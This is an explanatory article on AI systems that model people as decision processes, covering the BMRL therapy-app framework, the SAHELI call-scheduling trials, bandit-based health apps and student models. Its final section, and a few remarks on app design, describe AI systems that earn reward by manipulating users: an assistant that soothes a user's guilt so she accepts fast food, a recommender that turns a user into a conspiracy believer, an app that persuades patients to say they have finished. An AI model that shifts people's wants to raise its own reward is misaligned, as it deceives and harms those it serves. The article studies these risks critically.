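| Different wants with the same behaviour, as with Ruth and Clara | None | A situation in which they would act differently |
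| A bias, false belief or missing option that the model leaves out | The AI can become surer of a wrong reward | A model with the right type of error |
| No assumption about how she plans | None | A judgement about what counts as a mistake |

A designer may not notice the errors in the fourth row, because a model with the wrong reward can predict behaviour very well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal but gets a few details wrong could easily be less accurate. The difference would be obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model predicts that she would ignore it.

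An AI could learn what goal a person's boring days served by following that person for long enough, but few companies have records that long. Many have brief records of large numbers of people, which make it hard to tell whether two users want different things or are at different stages of the same plan. The long records that exist mostly cover what people do online. One might show a student reading course notes every evening for months, but not the exam she passed or the job she got as a result.

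## Changing a person's behaviour by changing the model's parameters

A therapy app can't collect years of records before it starts helping, because a patient who sees no progress may quit within weeks. Nofshin and colleagues designed Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL) for such apps. The app assumes that the patient acts as an agent in a small MDP and estimates the MDP's parameters from her choices so far. It then works out which parameter to change, and when, so that her own best policy leads to her goal.

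The user's MDP is nested inside the app's. For one step at a time, the app can lower the burden of a session or make her more patient by raising her discount factor, for example by getting her to imagine the future vividly. Earlier systems that intervened on a modelled person changed only the reward or the state, so changing the discount factor was new.

### The chain model

The model represents the patient's progress as a chain of states numbered 0 to N, where N is the goal, plus a separate drop-out state. At each step she either acts or abstains.

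| Event | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She acts | Her choice | r_b, the burden (negative) |
| She moves up one place after acting | p_g | None until the goal |
| She slips back one place after abstaining | p_ℓ | r_ℓ (negative) |
| She drops out after abstaining | p_d, or p_d0 from place 0 | r_d (positive) |
| She reaches the goal | – | r_g (positive) |

The other three parameters are her discount factor γ and the sizes of the two interventions, Δγ and Δb.

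Only two plans can be best for her: keep acting until she reaches the goal, or abstain until she drops out. If she is k places short of the goal, the value of keeping going is

V_go = r_g × x^k + r_b × (1 − x^k) / (1 − γ), where x = γp_g / (1 − γ(1 − p_g))

The first term is the discounted value of the goal, and the second is the total burden of getting there. The discount for advancing one place is x. It equals γ if every session works and is smaller if some fail, because progress then takes longer.

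The value of giving up from place n satisfies

V_stop(n) = p_d × γr_d + p_ℓ × (r_ℓ + γV_stop(n − 1)) + (1 − p_d − p_ℓ) × γV_stop(n)

The three terms cover dropping out, slipping back and staying put. She acts wherever V_go is larger than V_stop.

### A patient who needs help in the middle

Suppose every session moves the patient up one place, recovery is worth 10 and the burden of each session is worth −1. If she skips a session, she drops out at the next step, which is worth 1, so skipping is worth γ today. The app can raise her discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.8.

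| Steps from the goal | Keep going, γ = 0.5 | Give up, γ = 0.5 | Keep going, γ = 0.8 | Give up, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.00** | 0.50 | **7.00** | 0.80 |
| 2 | **1.00** | 0.50 | **4.60** | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.50 | **0.50** | **2.68** | 0.80 |
| 4 | −1.25 | **0.50** | **1.14** | 0.80 |
| 5 | −1.63 | **0.50** | −0.08 | **0.80** |

She acts without the app's help when she is one or two steps away. With its help, she also acts at three or four steps, but at five she gives up either way. If she starts four steps away, the app has to intervene two days in a row, and then she finishes by herself.

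The other intervention would not help her. In Nofshin and colleagues' simulations, it reduces the burden by 0.4, leaving her with 0.6. At three steps, continuing would then be worth 1.25 − 0.6 × 1.75 = 0.20, less than the 0.50 she would get from giving up.

The example also assumes that on the day the app raises her γ to 0.8, she plans as if it will stay there. If she realised at four steps that it would be 0.5 again tomorrow, and expected no more help, she would foresee giving up tomorrow. A session today would then be worth −1 + 0.8² × 1 = −0.36, so she would give up now. The example therefore works only if she overlooks that the effect wears off or counts on the app coming back.

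### Beyond help, helped, and needing no help

Nofshin and colleagues prove that in every chain model, the app's best plan divides the chain into at most three regions. The app does nothing when the patient is far from the goal, because no worthwhile intervention would get her to act. It intervenes at every step in the middle region, and does nothing near the goal, because she acts anyway. Some patients have no middle region, for instance if neither intervention affects them.

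The proof relies on the small penalty the app receives for each intervention. An intervention that doesn't change her choice only adds a penalty, so the best plan leaves it out. In the middle region, she would give up if the app skipped a single intervention, and the earlier ones would be wasted, so the app should either intervene throughout the region or not at all. If both interventions would work, the app uses the one with the smaller penalty.

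An app may therefore stop intervening with a patient it could have helped. Suppose it gains 1 if she recovers, loses 1 if she drops out and loses 1.5 for each intervention. If she is three steps from recovery, one intervention improves the outcome by 2, so the app intervenes. If she is four steps away, she needs two interventions. The app would lose 3 by making them, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it lets her drop out. To an observer, she looks the same as a patient whom no intervention would help.

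Nofshin and colleagues say that designers should consider fairness between groups. This region is one place where unfairness could arise. A patient with two jobs may find each session more of a burden and need help more often. An app that limits its messages would stop messaging her sooner than it would a patient with free afternoons.

### AI equivalence

A chain is a crude picture of anyone's recovery. Nofshin and colleagues argue that this need not matter as long as it leads the app to the right interventions. They call two human MDPs equivalent if

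π*_AI(s, a) = π̂*_AI(f(s), g(a))

for every state s and previous action a. The left side is the app's best intervention under one model, and the right side is its best intervention under the other. The functions f and g translate states and actions between the two.

Older definitions of equivalence require two models to have matching rewards and transition probabilities. This one doesn't even require them to predict the same behaviour. In the example above, any value of recovery between about 9.2 and 12.7 gives the same three regions, so the app doesn't need the exact value. Similarly, the app should leave a patient alone whether its messages have no effect on her or make her worse.

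Any human MDP for which the best plan has the three-region form is equivalent to some chain. To prove this, Nofshin and colleagues build the chain. They choose a value of r_g that makes the person start acting alone at the right place, then set Δγ and Δb so that each intervention reaches as far back as it should. They show that several more realistic models qualify:

- The patient becomes less likely to quit as she gets closer to recovery.
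- Progress has several measures, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, but they all reduce to one distance.
- Any of several events, such as a new injury, can make her quit at once.
- She has to take rest days to manage fatigue. (The proof for this case leaves nothing to chance.)

A patient who needs one push to get started and another when the pain has gone doesn't qualify, because she manages alone in between.

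Under this definition, a chain can be equivalent to a person without matching her behaviour. Suppose a patient starts keenly, flags halfway and needs no help near the end. The app should do nothing, then intervene, then do nothing. That is a three-region plan, so some chain is equivalent to her. But in that chain she is beyond help at the start, when in reality she is exercising every day, so an app that fits a chain to her behaviour would never choose it. In a chain, anyone who acts far from the goal also acts closer to it, so the app would predict that she will finish alone and would not intervene when she flags. The theorem guarantees that a suitable chain exists, but not that the app will find it.

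### Tests on simulated people

To test how well an app could learn these plans, Nofshin and colleagues simulated 200 people for 15 episodes each. Their app tried many random sets of parameters and kept the set that made the observed behaviour most probable. They compared it with five other methods. One learned directly which interventions worked, and another estimated the transition probabilities without modelling the person's decisions. Of the other three, one always raised patience, one always lowered the burden, and one intervened at random.

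When the simulated people followed a chain, the chain app matched an AI with complete information soonest. The app that learned directly from results needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random intervention. The chain app also learned fastest when people moved around grids of 18 to 70 states that reduced to a chain, because its number of parameters didn't increase with the size of the grid.

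The researchers then broke the model's assumptions one at a time, in 12 tests with a low and a high level of error. In most tests, one of the person's parameters changed randomly at every step, as it might with mood. The table shows the app's average reward in the sixth episode for half of the tests. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| What the chain model gets wrong | Chain, low error | Best rival, low error | Chain, high error | Best rival, high error |
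|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | **−5.5** | −14.8 | **−6.9** | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies | **−7.8** | −15.8 | **−20.7** | −21.2 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | **−14.4** | −36.0 | **−33.4** |
| Person sometimes picks a worse action | **−7.2** | −16.0 | −24.3 | **−23.4** |
| Distance to dropping out is wrong | **−10.1** | −15.6 | −27.3 | **−24.5** |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | **−15.6** | −35.8 | **−24.5** |

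A drop-out gave the app a reward of −50, so a difference of 5 is roughly one more drop-out for every ten people. Nofshin and colleagues count the chain app as better in 9 of the 12 tests at low error, although it has the better average in 10 of them. At high error it has the better average in 7, and most of the differences where it does worse are too small to distinguish from chance.

The exception is the distance to the goal. In that test, people moved around a grid that no single scale could represent, and the app's scale measured their distance from the goal incorrectly. Suppose the patient in the worked example cares about lifting her daughter, while the app measures how far she can raise her arm. The app may place her two steps from the goal when she feels three away. It then predicts that she will act without help, so it does not intervene, and she gives up. Errors in the distance to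 dropping out did less harm, and Nofshin and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritise measuring progress towards the goal.

They also conclude that modelling the burden well is particularly important, because even the AI with complete information struggled when the burden varied. That result partly reflects the size of the disturbance, which at low error could raise or lower every reward by up to 0.5. The goal was typically worth between 5 and 15, so the largest shift was at most a tenth of its value. Burdens ranged from 0.2 to 1, so the same shift was at least half of the burden and could turn it into a reward.

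The reported averages leave out simulated people who would not have reached the goal even with the best possible interventions. Nofshin and colleagues say including them doesn't change the ranking of the methods. But an insistent app would bother these people without helping them, so the averages are a poor guide to how often that would happen. The tests also never included two errors at once, and they assumed someone had already worked out how to convert a person's situation into a place on the chain.

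### Evidence from real people

There is some evidence that the chain model includes the right factors. *Now or later* fitted a similar model to students' work on a real task over a semester, and found that discounting, effort and the chance of success all helped explain their delays. The inferred discount factors also correlated with the students' self-reported impulsivity and procrastination.

An approximate model can sometimes be good enough for choosing interventions, too. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a system that decides when students may use generative AI. Its designers based their student model on a sample of nine and later found that some parameters were moderately wrong. The errors made little difference to the system's policy, partly because the policy depended heavily on the reward the designers had written for good teaching. A policy that depends more on the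 reward than on the student model is less affected by errors in that model, but it relies more on the designers' judgement about what students need.

The assumption that an intervention wears off after one step looks more doubtful. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that people get used to repeated prompts. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days, and found that repeated exposure was the main cause of several changes in how they interacted with the AI. The effects of exposure therefore carried over from one day to the next, although asking a chatbot for advice is different from following an exercise programme.

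Only a study of BMRL itself could show whether it helps. Nofshin reported in 2025 that one was under way, testing whether the framework improves behaviour in language learning. Learning a language is difficult at first and its benefits come late, and participants are easy to recruit. The report gave no results, and CHARM's *Publications*, a list of work by a Harvard research group and its collaborators, includes no such study among its 2026 papers.

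### Who decides that a parameter is wrong?

Nofshin and colleagues call a person's MDP maladapted when her best policy never reaches her stated goal. The abstract of Nofshin's 2025 paper describes the AI's interventions as a way "to correct human policies".

The patient's MDP already includes how much she values recovery, how much she dislikes the sessions and what quitting is worth to her. Given those values, quitting five steps from the goal is her best option. A designer can call it a mistake only by letting her stated goal override the rest of the model. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so her behaviour alone can't show whether it is right.

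Nofshin and colleagues defend the framework by arguing that people may not know what is holding them back, or may know and still struggle to change it. They cite research that links steep discounting to heavy drinking, and poorly calibrated rewards to unhealthy eating. They also say that designers should not use BMRL on anyone who lacks a long-term goal of their own, and that the AI must not change people's goals or manipulate them.

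This defence works well for the patient in the example. If each step is a day, a γ of 0.5 makes a benefit a week away worth less than 1% of its full value. Few people would stand by that on reflection. If she did not discount the future at all, she would compare 10, minus 1 for each remaining session, with the 1 she gets from quitting, so she would keep going from as far as eight steps away.

It works less well for a patient who values recovery at 3. With three sessions to go, continuing is worth 3 − 3 = 0 even if she is perfectly patient, and quitting is worth 1. She may have told her physiotherapist that she wanted a full recovery because patients are supposed to say so, or because she didn't yet know how tedious the exercises were. Her MDP still counts as maladapted, but quitting looks like a reasonable decision.

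Raising γ can get the first patient to continue, but no increase in γ will get the second to continue. A large enough prize would work for either of them. An app that can only make people more patient is therefore less likely to push someone towards a goal that isn't worth the trouble to her. This protection is imperfect, because vividly imagining recovery might raise r_g as well as γ by making recovery seem better than it will be.

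Some systems can check a person's state of mind against a fact. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) rewards its tutor for bringing learners' confidence into line with their stage of learning. A learner who feels like an expert but keeps failing has misjudged that stage. There is no equivalent test for patience, since a low γ may be sensible for someone with six months to live. Pain during a session may be a warning of further injury, in which case a badge that makes it easier to ignore would be harmful.

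### Goals and consent

Someone also has to choose the goal. The algorithm in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* lets each user have a different reward function, so an app can account for their goals and preferences. The shoulder patient could aim to sleep without pain instead of recovering completely, which might move her goal several places closer. The choice gets harder when an app supports several changes at once. Marks, Chang and colleagues address this case in *Personalizing AI Interventions in Multiple Health Behavioral Change Settings*. An hour of exercise may mean an hour less sleep, and the patient may never have said which she cares about more.

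People also change their goals, sometimes for good reasons. *Subjective functions* (2025) models this with a second MDP, in which each action is to choose a goal, and warns that such an agent may persist with a poor goal. BMRL keeps the goal fixed. The rule that the AI must not change the goal guards against manipulation, but an app that follows it strictly will also help a swimmer train for a competition that her shoulder can't withstand.

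A person can have a goal without consenting to every means of reaching it. A patient who agrees to reminders hasn't necessarily agreed to let a program estimate how impatient she is and act on that estimate. The readable parameters of a human MDP could help here. The app can show her a message that she seems to skip sessions because they are unpleasant, and she can reply that the real problem is childcare.

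Some interventions need more scrutiny than others. Nofshin and colleagues note that their formulas suggest further ways to keep people going, such as stressing the consequences of quitting, which lowers r_d. An app could lower r_d by giving a patient accurate information about those consequences, which may help her decide, or by making her feel guilty. Even for addictions, where it is easiest to argue that someone's habits work against them, *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) calls for human oversight to prevent "ethically problematic nudging".

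Consent also has to include the right to stop. In the simulations, the app's reward was 1 when a person reached the goal and -50 when she dropped out. Those numbers were for an experiment, but an app with similar ones would treat a patient's withdrawal as by far the worst outcome. It also couldn't distinguish a patient who drifted away from one who decided to stop after careful thought, because the model puts both in the same state.

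A designer could add a separate, penalty-free state for patients who say they have finished. Patients would need to control that option themselves, because otherwise the app could avoid the penalty by persuading those likely to drop out to say they had finished.

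## What trials with real people show

BMRL's results so far come from simulated people. The largest trials with real people tested a simpler model, the one SAHELI uses to choose which mothers ARMMAN's health workers should call. That project ran from spring 2020 to summer 2025.

*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes early models, built from the call records of over 300,000 women, that predicted who would drop out. In a pilot, calls based on the models' predictions raised engagement measures by 61%. But Mate and colleagues later pointed out that such a model can flag far more women than health workers have time to call, and that it doesn't plan who should get a call in which week. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't mean that a call would help.

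### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

The researchers therefore switched to a restless bandit model. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play. In a restless one, the machines also change while nobody is playing them. The model treats each mother as a machine with two states, and playing the machine means calling her.

An exact solution would need a plan for every combination of the mothers' states. With 7,668 mothers, there are 2^7668 combinations. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut, which is to score each mother separately and call those with the highest scores. SAHELI's priority scores are scores of this kind, known as Whittle indices. A mother's index is the smallest bonus m for which

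Q_m(s, no call) = Q_m(s, call)

Q_m(s, a) is the value of action a for a mother in state s, if the programme receives m for each week it doesn't call her.

In this invented example, three women have all missed this week. Once a woman engages again, she has a 0.8 chance of continuing each week, whether or not she gets a call. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Chance of engaging next week, no call | With a call | Gain next week | Whittle index |
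|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lata | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Sunita | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rekha | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If p is a woman's chance without a call and q is her chance with one, her index in this example is

0.9 × (q − p) / (1 − 0.9 × (0.8 − p))

The numerator is the discounted gain next week, and the denominator accounts for how long the gain lasts. A call raises Lata's chance of engaging next week eight times as much as it raises Rekha's, but Lata's index is about 20 times as high because Rekha would probably come back soon anyway, so calling her gains little beyond the first week. Sunita has the largest immediate gain, but she also often returns without help, so she ranks below Lata.

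A planner who looked only at next week would call Sunita first. Mate and colleagues simulated groups that mixed women who tend to return on their own with women who may never return. They found that planning only one week ahead could do worse than calling women at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout.

### The first trial

In April 2021, Mate and colleagues randomly assigned 23,003 women to one of three groups for seven weeks. All kept getting the recorded messages. Women in the usual-care group got a call only if they asked for one. In the second group, health workers also called about 225 women a week in rotation, starting with those who had enrolled first. In the third, they called as many women each week but chose them by Whittle index.

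To count engagement drops, the researchers measured how far the number of women engaging had fallen since the start of the trial in each week, then added up the weekly figures. A woman who stops listening in week 2 and never returns therefore counts again in every later week. The usual-care group had 1,944 drops. Calls in rotation prevented 101 of them (5%), and calls chosen by the model prevented 622 (32%). Each call the model chose added roughly 0.4 weeks of engagement, compared with 0.06 for each call in rotation.

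The difference between the model's group and usual care has a p-value of 0.044, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. But that comparison combines the effect of calling with the effect of choosing whom to call. The comparison with rotation isolates the effect of the choice, because both groups got the same number of calls. The model's group had 28% fewer drops than the rotation group, with a p-value of 0.098, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

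In the first week, all the model's calls went to women who were not engaging, compared with 64% of the calls in the rotation group. Of the non-engaging women called that week, 31% in the model's group were engaging by week 7, compared with 14% in the rotation group. These percentages overstate the model's effect if some of the women it picked would have returned anyway.

### Training a model to make good decisions

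The usual way to fit a model like this has two stages. The designer first makes the transition probabilities as accurate as possible, then uses them to calculate the indices. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, combined the stages. Their method trains a neural network as follows:

1. The network predicts each woman's four transition probabilities from her registration details.
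2. A program calculates her Whittle index from those probabilities.
3. It uses the indices to decide whom to call.
4. It estimates from past records how much engagement those calls would have produced.
5. It adjusts the network to increase that estimate, and repeats the process.

The third step is difficult because a slight change to one woman's probabilities usually leaves the list of calls the same, which doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Wang and colleagues replaced the strict list with one in which each woman's chance of getting a call rises smoothly with her index. They also found a fast way to calculate how each index responds to the probabilities. Earlier methods were about 100 times slower even with only 20 people.

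On past data, the new method predicted women's behaviour slightly worse than the two-stage method but was much better at choosing whom to call. One plausible reason is that a network can't fit everyone perfectly, and training it for decisions concentrates on errors that change who gets called, whereas training for accuracy also counts errors about women nobody would ever call.

A trial described by Verma and colleagues then compared the two methods in 9,000 women, split into three equal groups. One group got no calls from health workers, and each of the other groups got 300 calls a week for six weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Compared with that group, calls chosen by the model trained for accurate prediction prevented 181 drops, or 10%, and calls chosen by the model trained for good decisions prevented 560, or 31%. Since both models had the same two states and the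 same number of calls, the difference comes from how the researchers fitted the probabilities.

The accuracy-trained model's effect was only 10% here, surprisingly lower than the 32% for a similar model in the first trial. The trials covered different women and the models made their predictions in different ways, but chance may also have contributed to the gap. The first trial's p-value of 0.044 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 64%, so the true effect could have been much smaller or larger than 32%.

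### Why a crude model can choose well

The first version of SAHELI that ARMMAN deployed predicted individuals' behaviour poorly. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's estimates of how women would behave without a call were off by about 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for everyone could never be off by more than 0.5. Some of the error is probably noise, because the researchers had to estimate each woman's true chances from a short record. Still, over 12 weeks, a group of 5,000 women using the system had 30.5% fewer engagement drops than a similar group whom nobody called.

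This is possible because errors about women who stay off the list do no harm, and in the first trial about 97% of the women stayed off it each week.

Some errors about the women on the list don't matter either. Suppose the model puts Lata's chances of engaging at 0.3 without a call and 0.7 with one, when they are really 0.1 and 0.5. Both numbers are 0.2 too high, but the gain from calling her is still 0.4. Her index falls to 0.65, but she stays ahead of Sunita.

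The health worker can also ask about and help with problems that the model has no information about. A year after the calls, the researchers asked a sample of women whether the call had helped them listen more regularly. Of the 134 who remembered it, about half said they listened more after learning more about the programme. Another 21% said it helped to correct their delivery date or phone number, or to move the messages to a better time.

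The project team corrected other errors by hand. In the model, a second call works as well as the first. In pilot tests, a first call brought back 30% of women who were not engaging, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%, so the team increased the minimum gap between calls to 12 weeks. They also stopped calling women who had heard nothing for six weeks, many of whose numbers were probably wrong or no longer working. And they removed records distorted by network outages, which would have made it seem that whole groups of women had suddenly lost interest.

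A system that acts without a health worker or a project team would have to get more of this right by itself.

### From listening to health

The programme aims to improve mothers' and babies' health, and listening is only a means to that. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on health behaviour in a trial with 34,453 women. They randomly split the women into two groups and used the decision-trained model to choose whom to call in each. Health workers called only the women chosen in the first group, and those chosen in the second served as controls. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in asked her questions from a 23-question survey.

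Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three results:

| | Controls | Women who got a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Correct answer about the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

These results are encouraging but fragile. Even if the calls had no effect, about one question in 20 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so we would expect about one such result from a survey of 23 questions. This survey had two, and the iron result was not one of them.

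The figures also come from only the first two of three cohorts, which the researchers defined by enrolment date. They found no significant difference in the third. They suggest that women in that cohort already listened so much that a call could add little. That may be right, but leaving a cohort out of the main results makes a chance finding more likely.

The birth weight result is hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues take it as a sign that mothers were better informed, but 99% of both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The survey counted any answer of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, as correct, so a higher score may only mean that the babies were heavier.

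The comparison may also be biased. The model selected 4,495 women in the first group, but only 3,469 answered the health worker's call, and the researchers dropped the rest. The control group still included women who would not have answered. Women who answer a health worker's call may be more likely to take their supplements even if the call itself has no effect.

To make the groups comparable, Dasgupta and colleagues matched each woman who got a call with a control from the same cohort who had almost the same Whittle index. This balances the factors that determine the index, such as registration details and recent listening, but it balances willingness to answer a call only as far as those factors predict it.

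The survey probably removed some of the difference between the groups, since women in both had to answer another call to take part. About 47% of the eligible women who had answered a health worker took part, compared with 45% of the eligible controls. The gap would probably have been larger if the first group had been much more willing to pick up the phone.

A safer comparison would include every woman the model chose, whether or not she answered. Dasgupta and colleagues say that an earlier study did this and could not establish an effect on health behaviour, and they argue that women who never received the call diluted the result. That is a fair criticism, but the usual remedy is a larger trial or a calculation that allows for the share who answered. There is much stronger evidence that these calls keep women listening than that they change health behaviour.

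### Health apps that drop the MDP

An app that sends its own messages doesn't have to plan around a shortage of health workers, so it can treat each user separately. Designers could use a richer MDP for this, but they often use none. Contextual bandits are the most common learning algorithms in trials of such apps, according to Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*.

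A contextual bandit estimates the immediate reward from each action in the user's present situation and usually takes the better one, but sometimes tries the other to learn. It doesn't account for how an action will change the user's later situation, which is like planning in an MDP with a discount factor of 0.

The main reason for this choice is a lack of data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that works with an electric toothbrush and decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing. The trial had 79 participants for 70 days each, which gave the algorithm only 140 decisions per person to learn from. Trella and colleagues therefore fitted a single model to everyone's data, although they expected people to respond differently.

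A clinical trial also needs an algorithm that can run for months without anyone changing it, because the researchers have to register their methods in advance. Complicated models are more likely to break, and they can also be slow. For LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, Gonzalez and colleagues considered a bandit that allowed for many interactions between features of the user's situation. One simulated run of the trial with this bandit took more than 14 days.

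Unlike an MDP, a bandit has no direct way to account for delayed effects. Suppose a message adds 200 steps today but makes the user slightly more tired of messages, which leads to 250 fewer steps over the next fortnight. A bandit that learns from today's steps would send the message, while an MDP that includes habituation in its state would calculate a net loss of 50 steps and wait.

Designers have found ways to make bandits account for some delayed effects. HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes an algorithm for it that tracks a "dosage", based on the user's recent history, as a stand-in for the burden of too many messages. The designers of Oralytics instead changed the reward to include an estimate of how a prompt affects later brushing. In the walking example, the bandit would get a reward of −50 for the message. *Replicable Bandits for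 Digital Health Interventions* (2024) explains that such a reward lets a bandit approximate full reinforcement learning.

The approximation is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. If the message actually reduces later walking by 100 steps, not the estimated 250, the app will withhold a message that does more good than harm.

Delayed benefits are harder to build in, because little is known about them. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, looked for them in the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 inactive adults used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, if the person was available, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6. Because chance determined whether the app sent each suggestion, Qian could estimate how one sent in the first five weeks affected the person's daily steps in week 6.

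Averaged over those five weeks, a suggestion added 69 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. When Qian allowed the effect to change over time, the first suggestion added 344 steps a day, and each later one added about 3.4 fewer than the one before. This pattern may well be chance, because the intervals for these estimates also include zero and 344 steps a day is a surprisingly large effect for one notification to have more than a month later.

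If early messages do help people form habits, though, a bandit that learns only from the half hour after each message can't detect that effect. It would also do most of its trial and error in the early weeks, when its choices matter most.

A short-term reward can mislead an algorithm in the opposite direction too. LowSalt4Life 2 sends reminders when people arrive at a grocery shop or restaurant, and its reward is whether they open the app within 30 minutes. This reward makes sense at first, when people need to look up which foods are low in salt. Someone who has learned what to buy may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send fewer reminders even if the reminders still help. Gonzalez and colleagues expected this and accepted it, partly because people tire of reminders.

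There is still little evidence about whether the learning in these apps helps. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that everyone in the Oralytics trial used the app, so the trial had no control group and can't show whether people brushed better because of it. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised controlled trial to start in spring 2025. An algorithm that appears to have adapted to its users may only have responded to noise. *Did we personalize?* (2023) develops a test for this, using data from a later HeartSteps trial with 91 people.

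### Teaching software and the wrong student model

Designers of teaching software face a similar choice of methods. Schmucker (2025) explains that a simple bandit can find the teaching decisions that work best for students overall, and a contextual bandit can adapt them to what each student already knows. Full reinforcement learning can also find decisions that work well together, such as a worked example that helps only if a practice problem follows it.

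Finding these combinations usually requires a student model, which predicts how each activity changes what a student knows. Designers often use the same model both to choose a teaching policy and to simulate how well it will work. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill found that this can be badly misleading, because a policy that is best under one student model can fail under another.

For example, suppose a course has six lessons and then a test. Each lesson can teach a new topic or review an old one. In one student model, students never forget. In the other, they have an 80% chance of forgetting a topic before the test if they don't review it, and a 10% chance if they do.

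| Plan | Topics known at the test if students never forget | Topics known if they forget |
|---|---|---|
| Six new topics | 6 | 1.2 |
| Four new topics, two of them reviewed | 4 | 2.2 |
| Three new topics, all reviewed | 3 | 2.7 |

A designer who uses only the first model will choose six new topics and expect students to know all of them. If students forget as in the second model, they will know roughly one of the six. The simulation would not reveal this error, because it uses the same model as the plan.

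Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill propose filling in a table like this one before trying a policy on students. The designer simulates each policy under several student models, including some that were not used to choose it. A policy that beats ordinary teaching under all of them is more likely to work than one that does very well only under the model used to choose it. If ordinary teaching here means four topics with two reviewed, neither alternative passes, since each does worse under one of the models. The designer then has reason to find out how much students forget before changing anything.

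The robustness tests on BMRL took a similar approach, varying the simulated people while the app kept its chain model. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* also tests teaching policies on simulated learners who are stronger or weaker than expected. It finds that a more complex description of the student doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

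Testing across models can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If none of them includes boredom, a plan may score best in every column of the table and still make real students give up halfway through the reviews.

Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used existing data from real students playing an educational game to compare policies for ordering its concepts. Their method can compare policies that represent the student in quite different ways. They then tried the best policies on 2,000 real students. The adaptive policy scored 32% higher on a measure of achievement and did significantly better than both a random order and one designed by experts.

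## When the AI's actions change what the person wants

The sixth assumption is that the person's wants stay the same whatever the AI does. A human MDP has a single reward function, and no action by the AI can replace it. Nofshin and colleagues' app can make a therapy session less of a burden, but it changes the patient's reward only for a day.

If a patient's tastes drift as she gets older, the AI's model of her goes out of date. The problem is more serious when the AI can change her tastes itself, because changing them is then one of the ways it can earn reward.

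Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its designers trained it to maximise her satisfaction. Suppose, with some invented numbers, that it has two meals to plan:

| Assistant's plan | Satisfaction with first meal | Satisfaction with second meal | Total | Total by her original tastes |
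|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order healthy meals | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Order fast food and soothe her worries about her health | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

Guilt spoils the first burger, but by the second meal the guilt has gone. The assistant therefore earns more by making Alice easier to please than by giving her what she asked for. Her ratings would not reveal a problem, because she really is satisfied at the end. (The unobtainable rewards that Akagi and Kurashima studied are different, because they exploit wants the person already has.)

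### A reward that can change

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a dynamic-reward MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

A is the set of the AI's actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action can change both her situation and her cognitive state, with transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

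A designer could include θ in the state, as with habituation. This might restore an ordinary MDP and repair the predictions, but the designer would still have to choose which tastes the AI should aim to satisfy. Alice's second burger is worth 9 by her new tastes and 3 by her old ones.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a user conspiracy content. He initially values seeing it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and believers value it at 100. He would want the system never to show him such content before the change, and always to show it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

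### Whose judgement counts

They compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI:

| Objective | How it judges each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's wants at that moment | Over three steps, making the user a believer earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | By his wants at the end | It makes him a believer even if there is only one step |
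| Initial reward | By his wants at the start | If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the wants he would have had without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on those wants, and may still influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his present wants, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | By his present wants, looking one step ahead | It can favour influence that does harm later |
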